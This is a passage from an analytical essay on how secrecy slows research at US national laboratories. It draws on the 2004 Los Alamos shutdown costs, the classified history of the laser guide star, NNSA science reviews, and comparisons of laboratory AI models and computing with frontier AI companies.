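Livermore has advertised jobs for experienced AI researchers at roughly $145,000 to $220,000 a year. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. No national laboratory or university can match that, whether its work is open or secret, so most of the gap comes from limited public budgets and the AI companies' wealth rather than from secrecy.

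Secrecy raises salary costs because scientists want extra pay for giving up publication. In a 2004 study of job offers to young biologists, the economist Scott Stern found that jobs allowing them to publish paid about a quarter less. If AI researchers have similar preferences, someone who would take $180,000 for open work would want about $240,000 for entirely secret work. A laboratory that can't pay the extra $60,000 has to settle for a weaker candidate or offer something other than money.

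Offering time on open projects is one of the clearest ways a hybrid institution can offset a cost of secrecy, because the right to publish for two days a week may be worth a good part of that $60,000. AI companies have weakened the laboratories' advantage by paying far more, but strengthened it a little by publishing less of their own work.

### Secure rooms, separate computers and reviews

Secure space can take longer to get than a clearance. Contractors told the advisory committee that approving a facility takes 12 to 18 months. They blamed a backlog at a single accrediting organization and inconsistent rules on TEMPEST, which is meant to keep equipment from leaking signals that an eavesdropper could pick up. The national laboratories may not wait as long because they already have secure buildings, but a fast-growing AI group needs more secure rooms and hardware.

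The Pentagon's security agency approves defense contractors' classified computer systems faster. It took an average of 64 days to assess and authorize a system, well under its 90-day limit, not counting the time to design or build it. Even small updates can be awkward afterward, and contractors asked the committee for guidance on licenses and updates that they can't validate over the internet.

The daily delays are smaller but never stop. A scientist who does both open and classified work has two computers, often in different rooms, and has to leave their phone outside the classified one. If this takes half an hour of an eight-hour day, it uses about 6% of the scientist's time. That figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it suggests that over a long career, small daily delays could take as much time as the wait for a clearance.

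Publication review delays a paper after the work is finished. A few weeks matter little at a journal that takes months to accept a paper, but in AI a rival group may post the same result online in the meantime, and the paper may miss a conference deadline.

Some of these burdens could ease. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve some of their own storage areas for classified material, and a pilot program lets small companies and universities do secret work on shared systems that are already approved. A MITRE study of how security slows defense acquisition made more than 170 recommendations. A Pentagon official said shared classified services would resolve up to 70% of the issues in the study.

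Part of the laboratories' problem is supervision. In 2012 a National Academies committee found a perception among laboratory staff and managers that the National Nuclear Security Administration was micromanaging them, Lab Manager reported. The committee judged that safety and security systems had become strong enough to need no special attention, and recommended less reporting and paperwork. The Department of Energy was still revising its rules in 2026, when it announced new operating directives in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*.

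### The 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos

In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos stopped nearly all work there, and government auditors later examined the cost in unusual detail. On July 7, staff had reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what happened.

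The shutdown, officially a "stand-down", was much shorter for some people than others. Los Alamos sorted its work into 384 activities and rated 341 of them low risk, including administration and unclassified computing. Almost all of these resumed by mid-August. The 18 riskiest, which involved hazards such as nuclear materials or removable classified disks, mostly resumed between October and February. A few experiments continued under special supervision until May 2005.

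The $370 million often quoted as the cost of the Los Alamos stand-down is an upper limit. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) compares it with the laboratory's estimate of $121 million and concludes that neither is accurate.

| Cost | Los Alamos estimate | NNSA upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labor on research programs | $74 million | $196 million |
| Support | $23 million | $154 million |
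| Materials, subcontracts and other costs | $24 million | $20 million |
| Total | $121 million | $370 million |

The estimates differ so much because Los Alamos had not recorded how employees spent their time. For example, if an office paid $10,000 a day in wages and 40% of its work was low risk, Los Alamos counted a loss of $6,000 a day once that work resumed. NNSA kept counting the full $10,000 until all of the office's work had resumed. The laboratory's figure is too low because it leaves out much of the support for stopped work. Including that support would raise the figure to about $155 million.

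Some of the damage occurred elsewhere. Sandia couldn't build 300 neutron generators, weapon components costing $75,000 each, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. At the magnet laboratory, a research center open to outside scientists, visitors lost at least 135 days of magnet time, and Los Alamos flew several groups home. By the end of fiscal 2005, managers said almost all programs had recovered, though some had less time left for tests.

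GAO couldn't separate the cost of securing classified disks at Los Alamos from the cost of fixing safety problems there. But the Energy Department also ordered its other sites to stop using such disks until they had counted them all, and that order was unrelated to the safety problems. Those sites reported costs of $13.2 million, about 93% of it at NNSA sites. Livermore spent $4.7 million, Sandia $2.6 million, and Argonne about $36,000.

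As a rough comparison, if the disk problem cost Los Alamos four times what it cost Livermore, the total would be about $19 million, or 15% of Los Alamos's own estimate. The true share could be higher, because Los Alamos's classified work stayed suspended for months. The laboratory certainly had extensive safety problems as well. In the 15 months before the shutdown, accidents there included acid burns, plutonium contamination and several near-fatal electrical incidents.

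The missing disks had never existed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that two employees had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory, and that the laboratory fired them. The secrecy-related part of the shutdown thus came from a record-keeping error. Los Alamos had once held more than 80,000 removable classified items, each of which someone could misplace or miscount. By March 2005 it had cut that number to about 20,000, partly by moving files onto secure networks.

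Open work reduced the disruption. Scientists who couldn't run hazardous experiments wrote papers, planned, and caught up on unclassified projects they had put off. A laboratory that did only secret work would have had less for them to do.

Los Alamos's operating costs were about $2 billion in fiscal 2004, so $121 million was about 6% of a year's spending and $370 million about 18%. If a shutdown on that scale happened once in 20 years, the average loss would be 0.3% to 0.9% a year, even including the safety-related part. That is small compared with a secrecy loss, *L*, of 30%. Ordinary delays and missing colleagues probably matter far more than rare crises, although auditors focus mostly on the crises.

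### When security reached open science

Five years before the shutdown, a spying scandal changed how even the open laboratories worked. In March 1999, Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist whom investigators suspected of giving nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information, but never with spying. After nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized for his treatment. In 2000, two Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the national laboratories.

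The Energy Department responded to the scandal with tighter controls, including lie-detector tests and stricter reviews of foreign visitors. In October 2000 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson set up a commission on science and security under John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary. Its 19 members included William Webster, a former CIA director, and Burton Richter, a former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, according to the American Institute of Physics.

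The commission had to examine all the laboratories because many of the new measures "deeply affected unclassified work and open science laboratories", according to an account published by the American Physical Society. A physicist at a laboratory with almost no secrets could face some of the same controls as a weapons designer. The commission's 2002 report concluded that the department's practices were endangering both its security and its science (Scorcia 2002).

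Part of the trouble was that scientists and security officials disagreed about what needed protection. The commission found "deeply held differences" between them, according to Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* (2002). Layers of management made these differences hard to settle. The commission's *Science and Security in the 21st Century* (2002) recommended giving responsibility for security to the managers who run the research, as with safety. A manager responsible for both can notice when a rule places a heavy burden on research but adds little protection.

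The department said it had begun work on 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations. The commission did not estimate how much research was lost, so its findings can't be converted into a value of *L*. They do show a weakness of hybrid institutions, which is that a scandal on the secret side can restrict the open side's ability to hire foreigners, receive visitors and publish quickly. The offset share, *m*, depends on all three. The 2025 entry ban affects open research at the NNSA laboratories in much the same way.

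### The security officials' reply

Officials who favored tighter rules in 1999 had serious reasons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox found the Energy Department's security and counterintelligence completely inadequate and said this had let China obtain classified information. The allegations led both the Clinton administration and Congress to propose stronger protections, according to Utt's (1999) Heritage Foundation paper, *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs*.

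Espionage also saves research time, but for the country that steals the information. Historians often estimate that Klaus Fuchs and other spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years on its first atomic bomb. The evidence is less clear for China. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that stolen information had probably sped up its weapons program, but they could not determine how much of its progress came from spying and how much from conferences, publications, declassified documents and China's own work.

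It is also hard to tell which security measures prevent losses. In 2006, after the shutdown and its thousands of corrections, a contract employee removed classified information from Los Alamos. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) calls this the latest in a series of incidents over almost a decade. The stricter rules did not prevent this incident, though they may have prevented others that nobody knows about.

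Los Alamos spent $4.1 billion on research in 2025. A secrecy rule that wasted 1% of its staff's effort would cost about $41 million a year, and would break even if it prevented one $410 million loss every ten years. The theft of a weapon design could easily do that much harm. The same rule would cost Lawrence Berkeley $12 million a year, but Berkeley has no classified research to protect, though it does have unpublished technology that a foreign company might want.

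## Has their research kept pace with open research?

If secrecy slows a laboratory's research badly, its discoveries should fall behind those of open groups. Outsiders can't check this directly because they can't count classified results, but they can learn more from projects that the government later declassified. The clearest example is the laser guide star, which military researchers and astronomers developed separately.

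### The laser guide star

Turbulence in the air blurs a ground-based telescope's view. Adaptive optics measures how the air distorts the light of a bright "guide star" and bends a flexible mirror many times a second to cancel the distortion. The guide star has to be close to the target in the sky, and few stars are bright enough, so astronomers could fully correct less than 1% of the sky at visible wavelengths. A laser guide star gets around this limit by firing a laser upward and using the light that returns from the atmosphere as an artificial star.

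In *Adaptive optics and the problems of classification*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled that adaptive optics was open research in the late 1970s. The Pentagon asked him to study its prospects, and he published his theory in an optics journal. He found that the method would work well on satellites, which are bright, but not on most of the objects astronomers study. The military then made the field secret.

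In 1981 Julius Feinleib, who worked for a Massachusetts company, suggested the laser guide star in a classified proposal to DARPA, according to *Making Stars to See Stars* (Collins, 1992). His version used light scattered by air molecules a few kilometers up. A year later the physicist Will Happer described a better one in a secret report for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government. His laser would light up a natural layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometers up, above nearly all the turbulence. Some people at the JASON meeting regretted that they couldn't tell astronomers about the idea.

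An Air Force team in New Mexico under Robert Fugate measured turbulence with a low-altitude guide star in 1983, and Lincoln Laboratory did so with one in the sodium layer in December 1984. Neither experiment corrected an image. Lincoln did that in August 1988 on a small telescope in Hawaii, using a low-altitude guide star and a mirror with 241 movable points. In February 1989 Fugate's team continuously corrected star images, making them about 10 times sharper.

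The French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie published the idea of the laser guide star in 1985. Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner of the University of Illinois began testing it in 1987, unaware that they were repeating military work. According to Lincoln Laboratory's own history, Humphreys, Bradley and Herrmann's *Sodium-layer Synthetic Beacons for Adaptive Optics*, several people apparently thought of the idea independently in the early 1980s.

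| Step | Secret program | Open astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1981 and 1982 | 1985 |
| First tests of a laser guide star | 1983 | 1987 |
| Images corrected with a laser guide star | 1988 | 1995, on an observatory's own telescope |

The government released much of the work in May 1991. Fugate presented it to nearly 400 people at an astronomy meeting in Seattle. *Revolutionary Imaging*, by the Air Force historian Duffner, describes astronomers' shock at learning that the research had been going on since 1982.

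Collins gives two main reasons for the release. Cleared researchers knew from open publications and from talking with a National Science Foundation official that astronomers were about to repeat their work at public expense. The Cold War was also ending, and the missile defense program had canceled the ground-based laser that had been a main reason for the research.

### What secrecy cost astronomers

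Secrecy delayed the idea of laser-guided adaptive optics by only three or four years, until Foy and Labeyrie published it, but repeating the engineering took longer. In *Adaptive Optics in Astronomy* (1994), Thompson describes an "uncanny overlap" between what the military had built and what astronomers had proposed. Thompson estimated that the release of the military work let astronomers expect laser-guided systems five to ten years sooner.

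That was a forecast, and progress was slow even after astronomers had the military's results. Observatories first demonstrated laser guide stars on their own telescopes in 1995 and 1996 (Rigaut, 2015, *Astronomical Adaptive Optics*). The Keck Observatory in Hawaii, which later produced most of the resulting science, followed in 2003. Astronomers needed years to solve the technical problems that came with the lasers. Publishing all the military's work in 1982 would have saved them nine years at most, and probably fewer.

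Dyson's judgment was harsher. He said classification "stops progress both inside and outside", because astronomers saw no point in competing with the military's budget and the people inside cared only about having a working system. But some open research continued, and in late 1989 a European team obtained sharp infrared images with an adaptive optics system using natural guide stars. By then both military teams had corrected images with a laser, so progress inside hadn't stopped either. Dyson's memory may also be unreliable on details. In Web of Stories' *Claire Max and adaptive optics*, he credits the sodium guide star to Claire Max, a physicist at Livermore, whereas Collins credits Happer.

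The secret program was clearly ahead of open astronomy, by about seven years in correcting images. But the military had far more money, so its lead doesn't show that secrecy was harmless. The same people might have moved faster with outside critics, though this can't be tested.

Hybrid institutions helped most with moving the technology into open use. Max had trained as an astronomer and held a clearance, so she understood what astronomers were missing and knew whom to persuade. She and sympathetic Air Force scientists spent seven years pressing for release. Afterward, she recalled in the podcast *Laser Guide Star*, she asked the committee that runs Livermore's Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) program to fund a guide star for astronomy. Her group adapted a powerful laser that Livermore had built to separate uranium isotopes, and in 1996 it demonstrated a laser guide star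 at the Lick Observatory in California. Lincoln developed a much more compact laser for the same purpose.

Astronomers received most of these benefits, while the offset share, *m*, includes only benefits to the cleared researchers. Those researchers gained mainly by being able to read what Foy, Labeyrie and Thompson published, but by then they had already tested the idea themselves.

Secret research does not always start ahead of open research. In 1959 the Pentagon classified a million-dollar project to build the first laser, based on a proposal by the physicist Gordon Gould. The dispute behind that decision delayed both the project and its rivals at Bell Labs, according to Hecht's *The First Time the Laser Was Classified*. Gould could not get a clearance to work on his own idea. Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories, a company laboratory in California, built the first laser in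 May 1960. Classification did more damage here because several groups were already close to success and the secret project lost Gould, its most important person.

### The National Academies' review

Around 2010, Congress worried that the NNSA laboratories could not maintain the quality of their science, and it asked the National Academy of Sciences to check. In 2013, a committee led by Charles Shank, a former director of Lawrence Berkeley, called the capabilities behind the weapons work "healthy and vibrant" and found no scientific problem that would prevent the laboratories from certifying the nuclear stockpile, according to the academy's announcement, *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013).

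The full report, the National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), rates the basic science as excellent at all three laboratories. Livermore's papers in chemistry and materials were cited more than the average for those fields. Of the five Energy Department laboratories compared, Los Alamos published the second most on materials, after Oak Ridge, which does mostly open research. The laboratories supplied these figures, and the publication counts are not adjusted for laboratory size.

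The committee relied mainly on its members' expert judgment. They met more than 300 scientists, engineers and managers, but the laboratories arranged the sessions, and nobody systematically chose which projects to discuss. The National Research Council also limited the review to research closely connected with nuclear weapons. Expert visitors can recognize good work, so the favorable verdict deserves some weight. But secrecy can slow even an excellent laboratory, and the committee did not try to estimate by how much.

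The committee did find signs of isolation. In 2012, after a scandal over another agency's lavish conference, the government restricted travel to scientific meetings. The committee objected that classification already cut weapons scientists off from the rest of science, and that missing open conferences would make this worse. A hybrid institution depends on such meetings to bring in new methods, so the travel rules probably lowered *m*, even though they had nothing to do with secrecy.

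Time accounting may have had a similar effect. Some young scientists said they could hardly discuss a problem with a colleague unless the colleague had a project to charge the time to. Others divided their weeks among as many as seven projects. These rules discourage informal conversations in which someone doing open research might help a cleared colleague.

Livermore's National Ignition Facility uses giant lasers to squeeze hydrogen fuel until it fuses. Its campaign to reach ignition, a self-sustaining burn, had failed by the end of 2012, and the laboratory did not achieve ignition until December 2022. Predictions from computer models had been too optimistic. The committee said the campaign had "struggled with embracing inclusiveness" and had made too little use of experts from other laboratories and from weapons physics. It did not blame classification, so the case mainly shows that a well-funded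 laboratory can miss useful criticism even when the critics are easy to reach.

Kramer (2013), in *Weapons labs hampered by restrictions on experiments, panel finds*, reported a committee's warning that excessive safety requirements and micromanagement were stifling experiments at the weapons labs. The committee was more worried about these rules and paperwork than about secrecy. An open laboratory under the same department could have had much the same trouble.

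### Why papers, patents and hiring figures mislead

Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) projects are the easiest part of the weapons laboratories' work to count because they produce papers, patents and new employees. According to the review, LDRD is the laboratories' main way of supporting new ideas, training staff and working with universities.

The hiring figures are the most relevant to cleared work, because postdocs who stayed could bring open methods into secret projects. Livermore hired about 80% of its technical staff from among its postdocs, many of whom had LDRD support. Los Alamos had hosted 1,800 postdocs since 2003 and hired about 27% of them, or roughly 490 people in ten years. University groups usually lose the AI researchers they train to companies or other universities. The figures date from before AI companies began to compete seriously for the same people,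 and they don't show how many of those hired went on to do classified work.

Paper counts are a worse measure, because a laboratory could publish twice as many papers either because its scientists had become more productive or because managers had moved them from secret projects to open ones. Patent counts have a similar problem, since a secrecy order can keep an invention out of the public record for years.

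Even an auditor with access to everything would find it hard to compare open and secret projects fairly, because managers do not assign them at random. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research ideas, of which the best 20 would yield four good papers each and the other 80 would yield 1.5 each. If managers choose the best 20 for open LDRD projects and put the rest into classified programs, the auditor will find that secret projects produce over 60% fewer good papers per project, even though secrecy did not reduce the output of any of them.

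The bias can also run the other way. A laboratory may assign its most experienced people to urgent weapons problems, and their skill could hide losses caused by secrecy. Successful projects may also start in the open and become classified as they near use, which makes open research look less successful than it was.

A fairer comparison would follow the same scientists as they move between open and classified work. Reviewers with security clearances could judge the quality of their papers and classified reports without knowing when each person changed jobs. Some bias would remain, because people who choose to move may differ from those who stay.

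### Do the laboratories build frontier models?

The laboratories train their own AI models, but none is a frontier model. The best-known is AuroraGPT, a language model for science that Argonne named after its Aurora supercomputer. LDRD funded it, according to *AuroraGPT*, a presentation by one of its scientists (Thakur, 2025).

An early report, TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, said that Argonne was training a model with a trillion weights. The version described on the project page, ALCF's *AuroraGPT*, has 7 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The page describes AuroraGPT as a pilot project for developing methods, so it would be unfair to judge it only as a rival to ChatGPT.

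A common rule of thumb makes it possible to compare the scale of training runs. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Multiplying 6 operations by AuroraGPT's 7 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens gives an estimate of about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train it. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 450 times as many. AI companies have since released much better models.

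Argonne used only a small part of its supercomputer, Aurora, for the 7-billion-weight model. The training team's slides, also titled *AuroraGPT*, show a run on 64 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes, and runs on 256 and 520 nodes for a smaller model. A public supercomputer has to serve many research projects, so AuroraGPT could not use the whole machine for months at a time.

The project did produce useful tools, which other groups can adopt without using AuroraGPT. Developers have to remove duplicate documents from training data because repeated text wastes effort and encourages a model to memorize. Argonne's researchers published a deduplication method that Thakur describes as 270% faster than a standard one and equally accurate. They also built a tool that chooses among programs for extracting text from scientific papers, so that difficult pages get a better but slower program.

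For everyday research, Argonne mostly runs models made elsewhere. In September 2025 it offered its scientists about 30 models, including four versions of AuroraGPT. The others included models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and six from the Chinese company Alibaba. Argonne could download the weights of all of these and run the models on its own machines. By May 2026 its service also offered commercial models and specialized scientific ones, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026).

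At the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam in 2025, scientists tried commercial models on more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 answers. A participant from Brookhaven National Laboratory reported that an OpenAI model had helped derive an equation nobody had found before, despite making quite a few errors. The laboratory supplied the problem and the expertise to spot the model's mistakes.

Newer projects follow a similar division of labor. The Transformational AI Models Consortium is developing models for scientific discovery, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is building an AI system that controls electron microscopes. The system will examine weapons materials, choose the next measurement and repeat the process with little human help. The laboratory had analyzed fewer than 10 samples of an important uranium alloy in three years, and it aims for 10 every three months, which would be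 at least 12 times as fast (PNNL, 2026). National laboratories have an advantage in this kind of work because few AI companies could obtain the alloy or would know which measurements mattered.

AuroraGPT is an open project, so it is small because of limited resources, not secrecy. Researchers on the open side of a hybrid institution can therefore teach cleared staff how to use and test a frontier model, but they can't supply the model itself.

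### El Capitan and Colossus 2

The difference in computing resources is easiest to see in electricity use. Livermore's El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts on the Top500 supercomputer ranking test. Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Memphis, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is about 32 times what El Capitan draws.

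Power is only a rough measure of AI capacity. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, and companies use much of their capacity to answer customers' questions. El Capitan is also built mainly for high-precision physics simulations.

Livermore could still train a large model if it stopped nearly everything else. If El Capitan sustained 10 exaflops of the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI, repeating the training of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take about 44 days. Weapons scientists would lose the machine during that time, and Livermore would have only the equivalent of a 2024 model. A company also runs many smaller experiments before a training run and does extensive further training after it. Copying a finished model onto the machine makes more sense, even if the model arrives months late.

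### How much faster was Aires Tide?

Aires Tide, a test flight vehicle announced in June 2026, is the most prominent evidence that AI is speeding up work at the weapons laboratories. NNSA described it as "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing." The three NNSA laboratories designed it using the Venado and El Capitan supercomputers, and worked with a weapons plant in Kansas City. In May they dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful tests.

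The announcement did not give the cost or schedule, or identify the older vehicle used for comparison. Those details matter because a proof of concept can skip much of the testing and documentation that a production weapon needs. The team also used 3D printing, which can save months by avoiding special molds and tools. NNSA did not separate those savings from the effect of AI or name the AI models involved.

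Even if both ratios are exactly right, they compare new and old manufacturing methods within the weapons program, so they don't measure how much secrecy slows the work. Suppose the traditional method would have taken 70 weeks and Aires Tide took 10. An open team with the latest models and the same equipment might have needed only eight. Secrecy would then have reduced the speed of the work by 20%, despite the sevenfold improvement.

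A useful trial would give the same design problem to three kinds of team with equal skills and budgets. Open teams would use any tool and consult anyone. Isolated teams would follow the rules of a classified program and have no open colleagues. Hybrid teams would follow the same rules but could send general problems to an open group and bring back its methods. If *O*, *S* and *H* are the average speeds of the open, isolated and hybrid teams, then

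*L* = (*O* − *S*) / *O*

*m* = (*H* − *S*) / (*O* − *S*)

The table shows an invented result.

| Team | Weeks to a design that passes its tests | Speed relative to the open team |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 1.00 |
| Isolated | 14 | 0.71 |
| Hybrid | 12 | 0.83 |

Here secrecy slows the isolated team by 29%, and open colleagues help the hybrid team recover about 42% of the lost speed. That is less than half, even though the hybrid team finished midway between the other two, because *m* compares speeds, not weeks.

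The laboratories could run this trial on a harmless vehicle and impose the security rules artificially, so that anyone could inspect the results. They would need many teams, since one exceptional engineer could affect the results more than the rules do. They could also vary the age of the AI models available to the isolated and hybrid teams, to measure how much the deployment lag matters. But a trial lasting a few months wouldn't measure the effect of losing people who never joined a classified program because they were foreign, wanted to publish or didn't want to wait for a clearance.
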